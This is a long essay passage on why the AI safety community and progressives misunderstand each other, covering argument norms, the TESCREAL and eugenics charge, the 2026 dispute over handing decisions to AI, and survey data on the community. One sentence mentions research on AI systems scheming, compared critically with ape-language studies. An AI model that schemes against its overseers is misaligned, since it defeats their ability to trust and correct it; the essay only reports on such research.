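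To people who follow either norm, the other looks like a character flaw. *Decoupling vs contextualizing norms*, a forum post, quotes Nerst as saying that a decoupler's disclaimer strikes contextualizers as "a lack of empathy for those threatened", while their refusal to accept it strikes the decoupler as "naked bias and an inability to think straight". In the post's hypothetical example, data show that people born in even-numbered years commit murder at twice the normal rate. A decoupler would state the fact and resent any demand for a disclaimer, whereas a contextualizer would want the speaker to add that this is no reason to treat anyone born in an even year as a criminal.

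Neither norm requires anyone to say something false, so the difference between them is not about honesty. Dishonest people can misuse both, whether by repeating true stories about a group's worst members to ruin its reputation or by accusing someone who asks a fair question of having an agenda to avoid answering.

The difference is also not one of intelligence, although the word "decoupling" can suggest that it is. Nerst's term comes from the psychologist Keith Stanovich, who uses it for a mental ability. *The cognitive decoupling elite* (2018) quotes a summary of Stanovich's work that describes this ability as a main component of performance on intelligence tests. Keer gives the example of an argument that most university students accept: all living things need water, roses need water, and therefore roses are living things. The conclusion is true but does not follow, since the same reasoning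 would prove that mice are insects. A person who sees the mistake at once can still think that it is unwise to raise some questions in some meetings.

The norms don't correspond neatly to left and right either. *A high decoupling failure* asserts that there is no correlation, and *The context is conflict* (2018) reads Nerst as describing two ways of thinking that go beyond political positions. The AI safety community contextualizes when it thinks a subject is dangerous, judging even claims it believes by what other people might do with them. For years, Transformer reported, many of its members avoided public attention because talk of superintelligence might start a race to build it. Progressives decouple when they ask the public to judge a leaked company document on its contents and ignore the leaker's grudge.

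One critic of Nerst's distinction argues that everyone brings in some context, and that people disagree about which context is relevant. A reader of the forum post adds that contextualizers are not one group, because people with different political aims want different things taken into account. This correction is useful because colleagues can discuss whether a particular fact bears on a decision, but they won't make progress by telling each other what type of person they are.

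### An invented meeting

Suppose a coalition supports a state bill with two parts. The first would make developers test their largest models for dangerous capabilities. The second would require yearly bias audits of the software landlords use to screen tenants. The bill is short of votes, and two committee members dislike the audits. A safety researcher asks, as a hypothetical, whether the bill would pass without the audits. A housing organiser replies that this is what always happens. The researcher protests that it was only a question, and the organiser asks who else has heard it.

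To the researcher, the organiser has refused to answer a factual question and made an accusation. The researcher thinks that knowing how the votes would fall commits nobody to anything, and that a coalition that cannot discuss its options will choose badly. The organiser takes the question as an opening offer because, in her experience, people who say "hypothetically" in a negotiation are finding out what the other side will give up. She has promised the audits to tenants whom the software turned away, and she notices that nobody has asked about dropping the capability tests.

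Some of this quarrel is about substance, and better manners would not settle it. Suppose the bill has a 40% chance of passing with the audits and a 60% chance without them. If the tests have value *T* and the audits have value *A*, keeping both is worth 0.4 × (*T* + *A*) on average, and dropping the audits leaves 0.6 × *T*. Dropping them is better only if *T* is more than twice *A*. A researcher who thinks the tests might help to prevent extinction will put *T* far above that. An organiser who gives each a value of 1 will keep the audits, since 0.8 is more than 0.6. She may also doubt the 60%, because her members would stop lobbying for a bill that no longer helped them. If the chance without the audits were only 45%, dropping them would be better only if the tests were worth more than eight times as much as the audits.

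The quarrel over norms is about whether the researcher should have asked the question at all. Suppose the remark leaks, and the two committee members realise that they can get rid of the audits by holding out. If the chance of passing the full bill then falls from 40% to 30%, asking the question has reduced the bill's expected value by a quarter. A careful decoupler would therefore have included the organiser's objection in the calculation. But refusing to discuss the trade is also risky, because the committee may force the choice on the coalition later, when nobody has prepared an answer.

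The researcher could have asked the organiser privately before the meeting. If the organiser had answered frankly and they still disagreed, the dispute would have been about the audits. The dispute would have been cultural if both had been determined to keep the audits and the organiser still resented the question.

### How the safety community argues

People in the safety community habitually put numbers on their guesses, as the researcher did with the votes. Listeners can then see exactly how confident the speaker is and check the guess against events. Numbers also help two people find where they disagree. But a figure from a rough model looks just like one from a measurement, and a listener who does not know the custom may trust it too much or suspect a trick.

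*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) examines four activities to explain how the AI safety community sustains itself: online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. Ahmed and colleagues describe a hypothetical computer science student who worries about the ethics of AI. She joins a student group, finds forums that debate the future of humanity, takes a job building language models because of those debates, and reads the same forums in her spare time for ways to make the models safer. They argue that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other in this way, and that the community's moral convictions have fused with its claims to knowledge.

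That is plausible, but the study was designed to describe only the AI safety community. Law schools and trade unions also recruit young people, teach them a way of arguing and help them find work, so the study cannot show that AI safety is unusual. When someone shared the abstract on LessWrong, where regulars expect writers to put the main takeaway first, a reader complained of having trouble finding it.

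People in AI safety communities also use words that outsiders cannot easily look up. In a forum discussion about progressive students, one commenter blamed their behaviour on "Moloch", referring to Scott Alexander's blog essay about competition that makes everyone worse off. Another commenter pointed out that a search for the word leads to an ancient god instead. At the Stop the AI Race protest in San Francisco, one sign demanded a pause "if you aren't CONSISTENTLY CANDID". The joke depends on remembering how OpenAI's board explained its dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023.

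AI safety researchers often publish forum posts instead of journal articles. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how they use LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, which admits only people who have won the trust of existing members. They have good reasons to avoid journals. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, says even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". Peer review in computer science is often bad, and overworked reviewers hand papers to ChatGPT. Mainstream machine-learning researchers also share most of their work before peer review.

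David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers why they did not publish in the usual places. They said that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write a machine-learning paper, and were too busy. Language researchers complain that newcomers from AI safety keep rediscovering known methods. Another group of researchers has compared studies of scheming by AI systems with the ape-language experiments of fifty years ago, in which enthusiasts read too much into the animals' behavior. The community's largest donor, Coefficient Giving, paid for the criticism in this case, since it provides most of Transformer's funding.

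Alignment research may lack outside testing more than self-criticism. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reviews ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their own limitations in some depth, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Navaie coded the papers alone, and the sample is so small that the true share citing such checks could be as high as 28%. The review also had no matching sample from the rest of AI research, which may do no better.

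Insiders have made similar complaints. Around 2024, 17 prominent safety experts answered a survey about their community's mistakes. The most common answers, according to Transformer, were "overly theoretical argumentation" and "being too insular". A couple blamed the community for dismissing public outreach in favour of technical work. Richard Ngo, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, thought the field relied too heavily on fundraising and back-room deals. He said outsiders find it hard to trust people's stated motives when the results look the same as deliberate power-seeking. Daniel Filan, a researcher at the testing organisation METR, asked what people would think if the three biggest oil companies had all been founded by people worried about climate change. The survey covered only 17 hand-picked experts, so it cannot show how common these opinions are. But the experts had no obvious reason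 to side with progressive critics, who make much the same complaints about abstract arguments and closed circles.

### How progressives argue

Organisers on the left have a rule to "center the most impacted". Alex McCoy, who was head of left coalition at Humans First, told Transformer that the rule is practical because the people a technology hurts will fight hardest against it. Their testimony is also evidence. A tenant can explain what happened when she appealed against the screening software, which a test of its accuracy would not record. But she cannot say how often it happens to others, and nobody can testify about a catastrophe that has not happened yet. People are therefore likely to neglect unprecedented dangers if they rely mainly on experience, and uncounted harms if they rely mainly on calculation.

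Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, looked for a similar difference among researchers. They surveyed 93 people who work on AI safety or ethics, and interviewed 17 of them, about research that collects data directly from people, such as interviews or large experiments. Respondents rated the usefulness of different methods for studying four risks, including human extinction. Those who study AI in its social setting rated methods involving people 0.74 points higher than methods without them. This preference was 0.32 points smaller among technical researchers and 0.33 points smaller for future risks. If these effects simply add up, technical researchers had almost no preference when rating methods for studying extinction.

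In interviews, one technical researcher suspected that qualitative evidence was "easier to manipulate" than numbers. But another, who works in industry, complained of colleagues' "obsession with a single metric". Respondents in every discipline valued research with people more than they practised it. The main obstacles were lack of time, which they scored at 2.6 on a scale from 0 to 4, and lack of funding, at 2.3. Uncertainty about methods scored 1.6, and a preference for other work 1.3. One interviewee had to abandon a study that would have cost $300,000, while another put the price of a computational paper at under $1,000.

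Cost may therefore explain more of the gap than culture. But Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference that brings safety and ethics researchers together, which probably left out the people most hostile to the other side's methods. Researchers who conduct interviews are also a different group from progressive campaigners, even if they share some ideas about evidence.

Progressives also pay attention to who is speaking. One effective altruist with progressive friends explained that people from minorities are often dismissed when they describe their lives, so they assume a stranger from the majority is ignorant until shown otherwise. A newcomer who begins by saying that American poverty matters less than poverty elsewhere confirms the assumption. The friends were more willing to discuss poverty abroad after a conversation about hardship nearby, though none seems to have acted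 differently as a result. Safety researchers also use shortcuts to decide whom to trust. Alex Altair, who recently chose members for a research team, told Transformer that he has to vet a "random person from the internet", and that it is much easier to take someone he already knows.

Many progressives distrust economics, including cost-benefit analysis. A standard calculation adds up gains and losses no matter whose they are. In the invented bill, the audits would benefit tenants and the tests would benefit everybody a little. Dropping the audits could raise the total while leaving the organiser's members worse off, and she has good reason to object to a method that hides this. Her objection doesn't mean she is against evidence. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) supports effective altruism's aim of using evidence to do good, but finds the movement weak on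 AI's social and political effects.

### Words with two meanings

People who argue in the same way can still misunderstand each other if they use the same word differently. Gage lists several meanings of "safety" besides protection from extinction and from discrimination. MAGA populists use it to mean protecting children, and the tech right sees it as a cover for regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves.

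Philosophers also find the word hard to define. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, consider the simplest definition, on which any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI counts as AI safety. They find it appealing, but argue that it conflicts with how people in the field think and talk. On that definition, bias audits are a safety measure. If the researcher in the invented meeting offered to "keep the safety provisions" and drop the audits, the organiser could reasonably conclude that her tenants' safety did not count, even though the researcher was only using "safety" as the name of a field.

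The slogan "democratize AI" causes confusion because its two meanings lead to nearly opposite laws. The venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz uses it to mean open-source development with few rules, while Mozilla and the AI populists use it to mean public ownership and access. A safety advocate who knows only the first meaning may oppose the slogan because nobody can recall a dangerous model once copies are in circulation, even when the populist using it is asking for more public control.

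A coalition can avoid most of this trouble, including the confusion over "accountability", if it names the measure it wants before it agrees on a slogan. The measure might be a test before release or a publicly owned computing centre.

### O'Keefe's account of failed outreach

The fullest attempt to explain the difficulty from the effective altruist side is Cullen O'Keefe's *What Makes Outreach to Progressives Hard*. O'Keefe, who had moved from social-justice politics to effective altruism, was drawing on personal experience, including the failed appeals to law students at Harvard. Besides the refusal to rank injustices, the post blames:

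- memories of paternalistic foreign aid
- a focus on oppression within rich countries
- distrust of economics, which O'Keefe traces to the right's use of it to defend markets
- suspicion of groups whose leaders do not come from the people they claim to help
- a preference for changing whole systems through the state
- dislike of putting animals before people
- discomfort with ideas about future people that seem to threaten abortion rights.

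Several of these have little to do with AI, but the point about foreign aid has a close parallel there. O'Keefe observes that effective altruists and progressives nearly always agree on which aid projects were objectionable. Effective altruists conclude that donors should test projects more carefully, while progressives conclude that rich donors should not have so much power over poor recipients. A tenant-screening program that discriminates could divide them in the same way, with effective altruists asking for a better test and progressives asking why landlords may use such software at all.

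Readers soon offered evidence against O'Keefe's account. One reported that a new organiser at Harvard Law School had taken roughly two weeks to collect pledges worth about $20,000 a year. O'Keefe replied that the causes of the earlier failure might have been "more local to my approach". Another reader, who had discussed effective altruism with many students at Brown, found that they responded better to talk of careers and the long-term future than of charities. If those students were typical, O'Keefe's list overstates the resistance that AI safety would have met in 2021. The public quarrels of 2023 may have increased that resistance.

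O'Keefe's advice was mostly about presentation. It included a Yale student's description of a giving pledge as using "class privilege" for a more equitable world. One reader replied that seeing such a sentence on a local group's website would have put them off. A leftist reader who was also an effective altruist doubted that new wording would achieve much, because leftists want a fundamental criticism of capitalism and effective altruism does not offer one.

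O'Keefe warns effective altruists against one concession, which is relaxing their intellectual standards to please progressives. O'Keefe criticizes "a lack of intellectual rigor and openness in many progressive spaces", and the nearest thing to an example in the post is the claim that many progressives blame extreme poverty entirely on past injustice, despite the evidence of economic history.

The best answer to the complaint about rigour is that O'Keefe examined common objections rather than the strongest ones, and any large movement looks careless when judged by what its average member says. The discussion under the post showed that effective altruists can be careless too. One commenter called socialism in American politics something "left-wing trolls say to offend right-wingers", and others pointed out that self-described socialists were winning elections. Another commenter compared "abolish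 the police" with open borders. Both are radical proposals with a body of research behind them, but only open borders is popular among effective altruists, whose willingness to take an idea seriously seems to depend partly on where it comes from.

The complaint about openness is harder to answer. If a group treats every awkward question as bad faith, it will have trouble finding out when it is wrong. *Decoupling vs contextualizing norms* accepts that some true statements are unwise in a charged setting, but argues that a society needs at least a few places where people can examine a claim on its own. The housing organiser needs such a place too, since her coalition would do well to decide in private, before the committee asks, whether it would ever trade away the audits.

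## The charge that AI safety inherits eugenics and transhumanism

Sam Harris and Ezra Klein fell out over race and intelligence, and many progressives refuse to treat questions about that subject as mere inquiry. Some also believe that the AI safety community has a long-standing and disreputable interest in the subject. Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, published the fullest case for this view in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. They traced the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do most of what human minds can do, to eugenics, the movement to improve humanity by controlling who has children.

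### The seven ideologies

Gebru and Torres blame the race to build AGI on seven overlapping ideologies, whose initials form the acronym TESCREAL. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a sympathetic introduction to their work, lists them in roughly the order in which they appeared:

- Transhumanism: people should use technology to improve their bodies and minds, perhaps until they become "posthuman".
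- Extropianism: intelligence and lifespan can grow without limit if free individuals and markets are left to it.
- Singularitarianism: AI that improves itself will soon overtake humanity and transform the world.
- Cosmism: sentient machines and uploaded minds should spread through the universe and re-engineer it.
- Rationalism: people can train themselves to reason better, and those who do should attend to AI.
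- Effective altruism: people should use evidence and calculation to do as much good as they can.
- Longtermism: improving the far future is a key moral priority.

The argument, which Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises, rests on four premises:

1. The same people and institutions turn up in several of these movements, and they lead and pay for the race to AGI.
2. All seven movements descend from eugenics by way of transhumanism, and they have kept some of its attitudes.
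3. They share a utopian aim, with AGI as the route to either paradise or extinction.
4. The pursuit of that aim is already doing harm, because companies build systems too general to test, at great cost to workers and the environment, while posing as guardians of humanity's future.

If all of this is true, the AI safety community belongs to the same project as the companies it wants to restrain.

### Founders and later arrivals

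The overlap in people is easy to confirm among the founders. Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* warned of doom from a badly designed AGI, wrote to the Extropian mailing list in the 1990s and co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. Yudkowsky, who was also on the list, founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which received more than $1.6 million from the investor Peter Thiel. People who expected superintelligence also helped to start DeepMind, one of the first companies that tried to build it. Its co-founder Demis Hassabis approached Thiel after a 2010 conference on superintelligence, and Thiel invested in the company.

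Some of the financial links are much weaker. Globaia lists $5.16 million from Open Philanthropy under xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, although the money went to the Center for AI Safety, whose director advises xAI. *Against TESCREALISM*, a blog post by an effective altruist, objects to this kind of guilt by association. It argues that if Thiel's money discredits everyone who receives it, a gift from him would discredit the Red Cross.

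The acronym is a poor description of people who joined AI safety later. About half of the seven ideologies were unfamiliar to the same blogger and to most of the effective altruists the blogger knew. Hinton and Bengio joined the cause after ChatGPT, and transhumanism isn't needed to explain why two AI researchers would worry about AI. Gebru and Torres can accept this, since their claim is about the people who set the goals and provide the funding, and they allow that many AI researchers have never heard of these ideas. But an organiser can learn very little about someone protesting outside Anthropic's office from a claim about the leaders of the AGI race.

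The acronym TESCREAL also groups opponents together. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks anyone who delays it is responsible for deaths. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan grants that the two share assumptions most people would find strange, such as that minds descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose common belief in elections would be the first thing a medieval peasant noticed. The comparison is a fair defence of using the term to understand Silicon Valley. The term is less useful for finding allies, which mainly requires knowing whether a person wants to stop AI or speed it up.

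### Descent and present belief

Some of the history behind the charge is accurate. Julian Huxley, the biologist who gave transhumanism its name in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society in 1959. The Extropians were the first organised group of modern transhumanists. Effective altruism has a different origin. It began with global poverty, and its founders, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, drew on the philosopher Peter Singer. The movement took in people and ideas from the other groups only later.

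Even if AI safety descended directly from eugenics and transhumanism, that would prove little about whether its claims are true. Rejecting an idea because of its origins is the genetic fallacy, and *Against TESCREALISM* points out that John Rawls, the philosopher of justice, also supported eugenics. On the Effective Altruism Forum, *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology* applies the same method to the critics, tracing their way of talking about millenarian beliefs to theological and political debates of the early and mid twentieth century. That history does not show that Gebru and Torres are wrong, just as Huxley's presidency of the British Eugenics Society does not show that AI is safe.

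Gebru and Torres answer that the attitudes survived along with the institutions. Torres collected examples in the Truthdig article *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks included "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children, although he noted in the same passage that IQ scores had been rising. Scott Alexander argued on his blog that such an effect was probably real but too slow to be a catastrophe. When asked in 2012 how he would design a eugenics programme, Yudkowsky gave a ten-part answer that included taxes and benefits based on a child's expected value to society. A decoupler would see this as an answer to a hypothetical question, but someone whose relatives were sterilised by the state of California probably would not.

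These examples show that several prominent members have been interested in the inheritance of intelligence. They do not show how common the interest is, because a critic picked them from decades of writing by a few men. They also do not show support for what the old eugenicists did. Bostrom has written that racism is unacceptable, and the World Transhumanist Association's FAQ condemned coercion. On LessWrong, *Genomic emancipation contra eugenics* defends the use of genetics in reproduction while looking for an ideology that would prevent a return to forced sterilisation.

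Part of the dispute is about what "eugenics" covers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eugenics* (2014) notes that the word's literal meaning, "good birth", suggests a reasonable aim for any parent, although its history ties it to forced sterilisation and the Nazi death camps. People who want parents to be free to choose embryos for intelligence think that free choice separates this from that history. Gebru and Torres call the practice second-wave eugenics, and many disabled people see in it the same purpose of having fewer people like them. The disagreement is serious but has little bearing on AI, because a person could think that genes have nothing to do with intelligence and still fear a machine that outwits everybody.

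### Bostrom's email

In 1996 Bostrom, then a 23-year-old graduate student, claimed in a message about candour to the Extropian mailing list that Black people were less intelligent than white people. He said that he liked putting the claim bluntly but that most people would take it as hatred, and he used a racial slur to spell out what they would hear. He denied disliking Black people or wanting anyone to treat them badly.

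Torres found the message in 2022 and wrote to people on the list to check that it was genuine. Bostrom apparently heard of this, and in January 2023 he published the message himself with an apology. He called the slur repulsive and mentioned his donations to charities, including one concerned with Black people's health. He took no position on whether genes contribute to differences in intelligence between groups and left the matter to experts. He also said he feared "smear campaigns".

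Anders Sandberg, a longtime colleague of Bostrom, said the email did not represent the man he knew, and that cultural changes had made it "significantly more offensive". People who had been students in the 1990s replied that it was just as offensive then. Gebru thought the apology and Sandberg's defence were worse than the email, because the two men had written them knowing the public would read them. The Centre for Effective Altruism publicly condemned Bostrom's words.

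Torres infers from the apology that Bostrom still believes the original claim. That goes too far, since a person can decline to answer a question without secretly having an answer. But Bostrom had answered it in 1996, and the apology did not retract that answer. He seems to have treated the slur as the offence and the claim about intelligence as a separate scientific matter, as a decoupler would. His critics thought the claim was worse than the slur, so an apology that separated the two was almost bound to offend them.

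People who joined the movement after 2023 are not responsible for an email from 1996, but they have some say in how their community treats its founders, and the critics had reason to watch its response closely.

### Utopia and present harm

Bostrom has estimated that the accessible universe could hold 10⁵⁸ digital people. By that estimate, lowering the probability of extinction by 10⁻⁴⁰ would be worth 10¹⁸ lives, more than 100 million times the number of people now alive. Torres asks what believers in such a paradise would refuse to do to bring it about.

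Brennan replies that philosophers in these movements mostly treat results like this as paradoxes and look for the error in the reasoning. The movements' large funders still support charities for people alive today. Like Price, Brennan adds that the case for working on AI does not depend on tiny probabilities. Longtermism could even make climate change more urgent. Ord puts the chance that climate change will cause human extinction at one in a thousand, which would matter more to a longtermist than to most people. In Brennan's view, Torres and the longtermists disagree mainly about the facts, and someone who expected no danger from AI would worry about the climate instead.

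This is persuasive about what most longtermists do, but someone could still act on the arithmetic. Not all effective altruists want the utopia. *Against TESCREALISM* gives the example of Brian Tomasik, who mainly wants to prevent extreme suffering and opposes both digital minds and space colonisation.

Gebru and Torres make a stronger argument when they say that hopes of paradise and warnings of doom both serve as reasons to build AGI, the warnings because a technology that dangerous ought to be in the right hands. This describes the case Anthropic's defenders make for the company quite well, but it does not describe PauseAI, whose members draw the opposite conclusion from the same fear.

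The paper's claim about present harm is its most useful part and barely depends on the history. Engineers normally test a product against the job it is for. A system that is supposed to do everything has no such job, so nobody can say what would count as passing. Globaia cites Galactica, a model that Meta advertised in 2022 as able to summarise papers, solve mathematics problems and more. Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days because users had made it produce authoritative-sounding nonsense. Developers can test a general model for particular jobs and dangers, and safety researchers spend much of their time doing so, but no list of tests covers every use. Gebru and Torres recommend "well-scoped" systems, built for a definite purpose. A safety researcher could agree with that without accepting any of the claims about Galton or Huxley. Brennan's essay deals mostly with Torres's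 other writing and does not answer this argument.

It is harder to show that ideology causes the harm. Gebru and Torres point to poorly paid Kenyan workers who labelled violent and sexual text for OpenAI, and to the energy that large models consume, but ordinary commercial motives would produce both. Belief in superintelligence probably mattered a good deal when DeepMind and OpenAI were starting, because few investors would have backed AGI for the profits. It explains much less of what has happened since ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. Gebru and Torres are fairly careful on this point. Their abstract, on DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, ties eugenics to the thinking behind "much of" the pursuit of AGI, not all of it.

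### What the charge does to cooperation

Suppose a disability-rights group has to decide whether to sign a letter with an AI safety organisation that asks for outside tests of powerful models. The director has read both sides and thinks the charge of eugenics is mostly unfair. Some members have read only Torres. The director can spend the next meeting defending people she has never met, or she can send a separate letter and avoid the argument. She sends the separate letter, so the joint one loses a signature even though she mostly rejects the charge and supports the tests.

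The accusation also alienates people in AI safety. A researcher who gives to malaria charities and came to AI safety because of ChatGPT may not go back to a meeting where somebody called the field eugenicist. Torres has received death threats and harassment, which Brennan condemns, noting that no prominent figure in these movements supports such behaviour. But a critic who gets such messages has less reason to meet people from the other side.

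The charge has spread well beyond the people who first made it. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) reported that some ethics researchers were already using it to deny the moral and intellectual legitimacy of work on alignment. The research institute Data & Society has since hosted Gebru and Torres for a discussion of eugenics in the technology industry. In November 2026 Silva and Oduro went further and argued that AI safety's neglect of anti-Black racism is to be expected given its intellectual roots. Their evidence does not establish this. They say the AI safety community developed mainly outside universities, but the papers they counted come from academic conferences, so many of the researchers who left out race may have no connection with Bostrom or the Extropians.

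Some people on the left reject the charge. Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times* (2025) featured James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and the researcher Eli Sennesh. The two had written an essay that defended left-wing futurism and treated the attack on TESCREAL as a conspiracy theory. Progressives like them don't see an interest in transhumanism as a reason to refuse an alliance.

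### Handing decisions to AI

In September 2026, Nathalie Maréchal restated this charge for people who work on technology policy. *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* (Maréchal, 2026) describes the large technology companies as in thrall to a cult that wants to automate away human labour and agency and replace democracy with rule by oligarchs. Maréchal had thought such beliefs too absurd to argue with until 2025, when the believers seemed to be in power. Colleagues in civil society said that the acronym TESCREAL put them off, and Maréchal was willing to use other names. Another name would still lump different groups together. Maréchal's leading example is Musk, and a reader would not learn from the paper that many rationalists and effective altruists want to stop what Musk is building.

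Two months later an argument broke out over almost exactly what Maréchal feared. Citing unnamed sources, Mills (2026) reported on 25 November, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. They argue that once statistics show a self-driving car is safer than a human driver, it is hard to justify keeping the person at the wheel, and that a machine better than any government at preventing disasters would raise the same question. Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". An old company slide that came out in a lawsuit described a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

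Amodei answered the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reported that he called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He distinguished between letting AI govern society, which he opposes, and letting it finish a task such as designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report. A follow-up, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), quoted his complaint that rival executives "repeat slogans" about human control without changing their products. Those rivals, including Sam Altman and Meta's Alexandr Wang, had a commercial reason to embarrass Anthropic. Anthropic had sold shares to the public only the week before, which gave it a reason to calm things down.

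The talk of free will went further than the evidence. Most of the remarks Mills collected were about particular tasks, and Amodei had also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases even if they made worse decisions than a machine. But in a 2024 essay he described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in people, perhaps based on human values. That is harder to fit into his distinction, because deciding who gets what is much closer to governing than to driving a car. Castro reported that Amodei cited earlier essays and interviews in which he had defended democratic oversight, but The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he did not address his previous remarks on the subject. Both accounts can be true if he did not discuss the remarks Axios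 had quoted.

Maréchal's essay predates the dispute, but readers it had persuaded could take the report as confirmation. Gebru and Torres had written of a quest for a "machine-god", and the slide in the report, from a leading safety-minded company, had a god on it. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, told Mills that belief in a coming handover was "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles, though only some of the people who expect it think it is good. Much of the AI safety community predicts that machines will take over important decisions because it is trying to prevent this, but an outsider who hears only the prediction may think the community intends it to happen.

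Maréchal also dismissed the approach of superintelligence as hype, but by November that view was much harder to defend. Mills reported that breakthroughs in mathematics and reasoning had convinced insiders that superintelligence was imminent, and Wang's remarks about a handover followed Anthropic's success with a "Holy Grail" problem in mathematics. But the objection to rule by machines and their owners does not depend on superintelligence being hype. It becomes more pressing as the systems improve, because the case for handing over a decision is strongest when the machine would decide better.

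## Who belongs, how people are treated and who stays away

A progressive who thinks the charge of eugenics is unfair may still feel out of place among AI safety people. O'Keefe's list of obstacles included suspicion of groups whose leaders do not come from the people they claim to help. The AI safety community's own surveys partly support that suspicion.

### What the surveys count

Effective altruists have surveyed themselves since 2014, and 2,078 people answered the 2024 round. LessWrong's 2023 community census received 558 responses. The sample closest to AI safety comes from AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (2024), which covered about 125 alignment researchers and about 250 effective altruists in other fields.

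| | Effective altruists, 2024 | LessWrong readers, 2023 | Alignment researchers, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 2,078 | 558 | about 125 |
| Men | 69% | 76% | about 90% |
| Politics | 70% left of centre, 4.5% right of centre | 32% liberal, 25% libertarian, 22% social democrat, 2% conservative | about 55% progressive, four people conservative |

Three-quarters of the effective altruists and about four-fifths of the LessWrong readers were white. Four LessWrong readers, or 0.7%, were Black. Half of the readers live in the United States, so Black readers make up at most 1.5% of the American readers. In the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running study of the American public, 17.6% of respondents were Black, according to the LessWrong post *the general social survey and the acx survey*.

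Both groups are young and highly educated. The median effective altruist was 31, and almost 30% of those who named a university had attended one ranked in the world's top 25. More than half of the LessWrong readers worked or studied in computing.

None of these groups has a membership list, so nobody can check how well the samples represent them. People who care less about effective altruism probably answer its survey less often. Many LessWrong readers have nothing to do with AI safety. AE Studio recruited almost entirely through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and would have missed researchers who avoid both sites. If women avoid these sites more than men do, the ratio of nine men to one woman overstates the imbalance in the field.

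### Left of centre but foreign to the left

Effective altruism has fifteen times as many members on the left as on the right, so it should not seem foreign to progressives. The gap used to be wider. *EA Survey 2022*, with 3,567 participants, put 76.6% on the left and 2.9% on the right. More of the change seems to have come from people relabelling themselves than from leftists leaving after the scandals of the next two years. The survey team could follow some people from one round to the next. Of those who had called themselves left-wing in 2022, 77% did not reappear in 2024, compared with 73% of the centre-left and 74% of the centre. Of the 228 left-wingers who did reappear, 61 now called themselves centre-left. However, those who came back may have been more contented than those who didn't.

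The label "left" also covers people who want very different things. LessWrong's census had 124 libertarians and 44 socialists, communists and syndicalists combined. Most of the rest were liberals or social democrats, who may vote for the same party as a union organiser but see employers differently.

In *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (2019), David Broockman, Gregory Ferenstein and Neil Malhotra surveyed hundreds of American technology founders and executives, compared them with campaign donors and the general public, and found a sharper version of this mixture. The entrepreneurs favoured redistribution to the poor and held liberal views on social questions and trade, but opposed government regulation of business, including protections for workers. Progressives usually treat taxing the rich and regulating their companies as parts of one effort to limit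 their power. They can therefore see someone who supports the taxes but resents the regulation as an opponent, even if that person sincerely feels like an ally.

The study covers people who run companies, so it is a poor guide to what alignment researchers think about AI. Alignment researchers lean the other way on AI regulation, which matters most to them, and roughly two-thirds of those in AE Studio's sample supported pausing or slowing AI development. The study may be a better guide to the rest of their politics. In a questionnaire on moral values, alignment researchers leaned towards liberty and gave less weight to compassion than the other effective altruists, who leaned away from liberty. A researcher could want the government to stop a dangerous training run and still think rent control is a mistake. A housing organiser who hears the opinion about rent first may stop listening before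 the researcher brings up AI.

The word "worry" can mislead when surveys ask about different risks. The General Social Survey asked the public about losing jobs to AI, while readers of Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, were asked about existential risk. The comparison seemed to show that the blog's readers were less worried about AI than the public, until the post's author noticed that the questions differed.

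### Group houses and private life

In the Bay Area, many members of the AI safety community live together in group houses, go to the same parties and date one another. Outsiders tend to hear about this before they hear about alignment research. *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI* (Greenwood, 2026) satirizes this by imagining that the United States had handled drones the way it is handling AI. In its scenario, a drone has fallen on somebody's great-aunt outside a Costco and aviation engineers are out of work, while recent graduates and bloggers earn large sums for studying whether superintelligent dogs will grow thumbs and fly drones into people. These researchers share houses, drugs and sex parties with employees of the drone companies they are supposed to check, and they call anyone who asks how the thumbs would work technically illiterate.

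The joke contains two serious complaints. One is that people cannot independently check companies whose staff are their housemates and lovers. The other is that a group that talks mostly to itself forgets how to explain its fears to anyone else. Greenwood offers theories about how this happened but admits to not knowing exactly.

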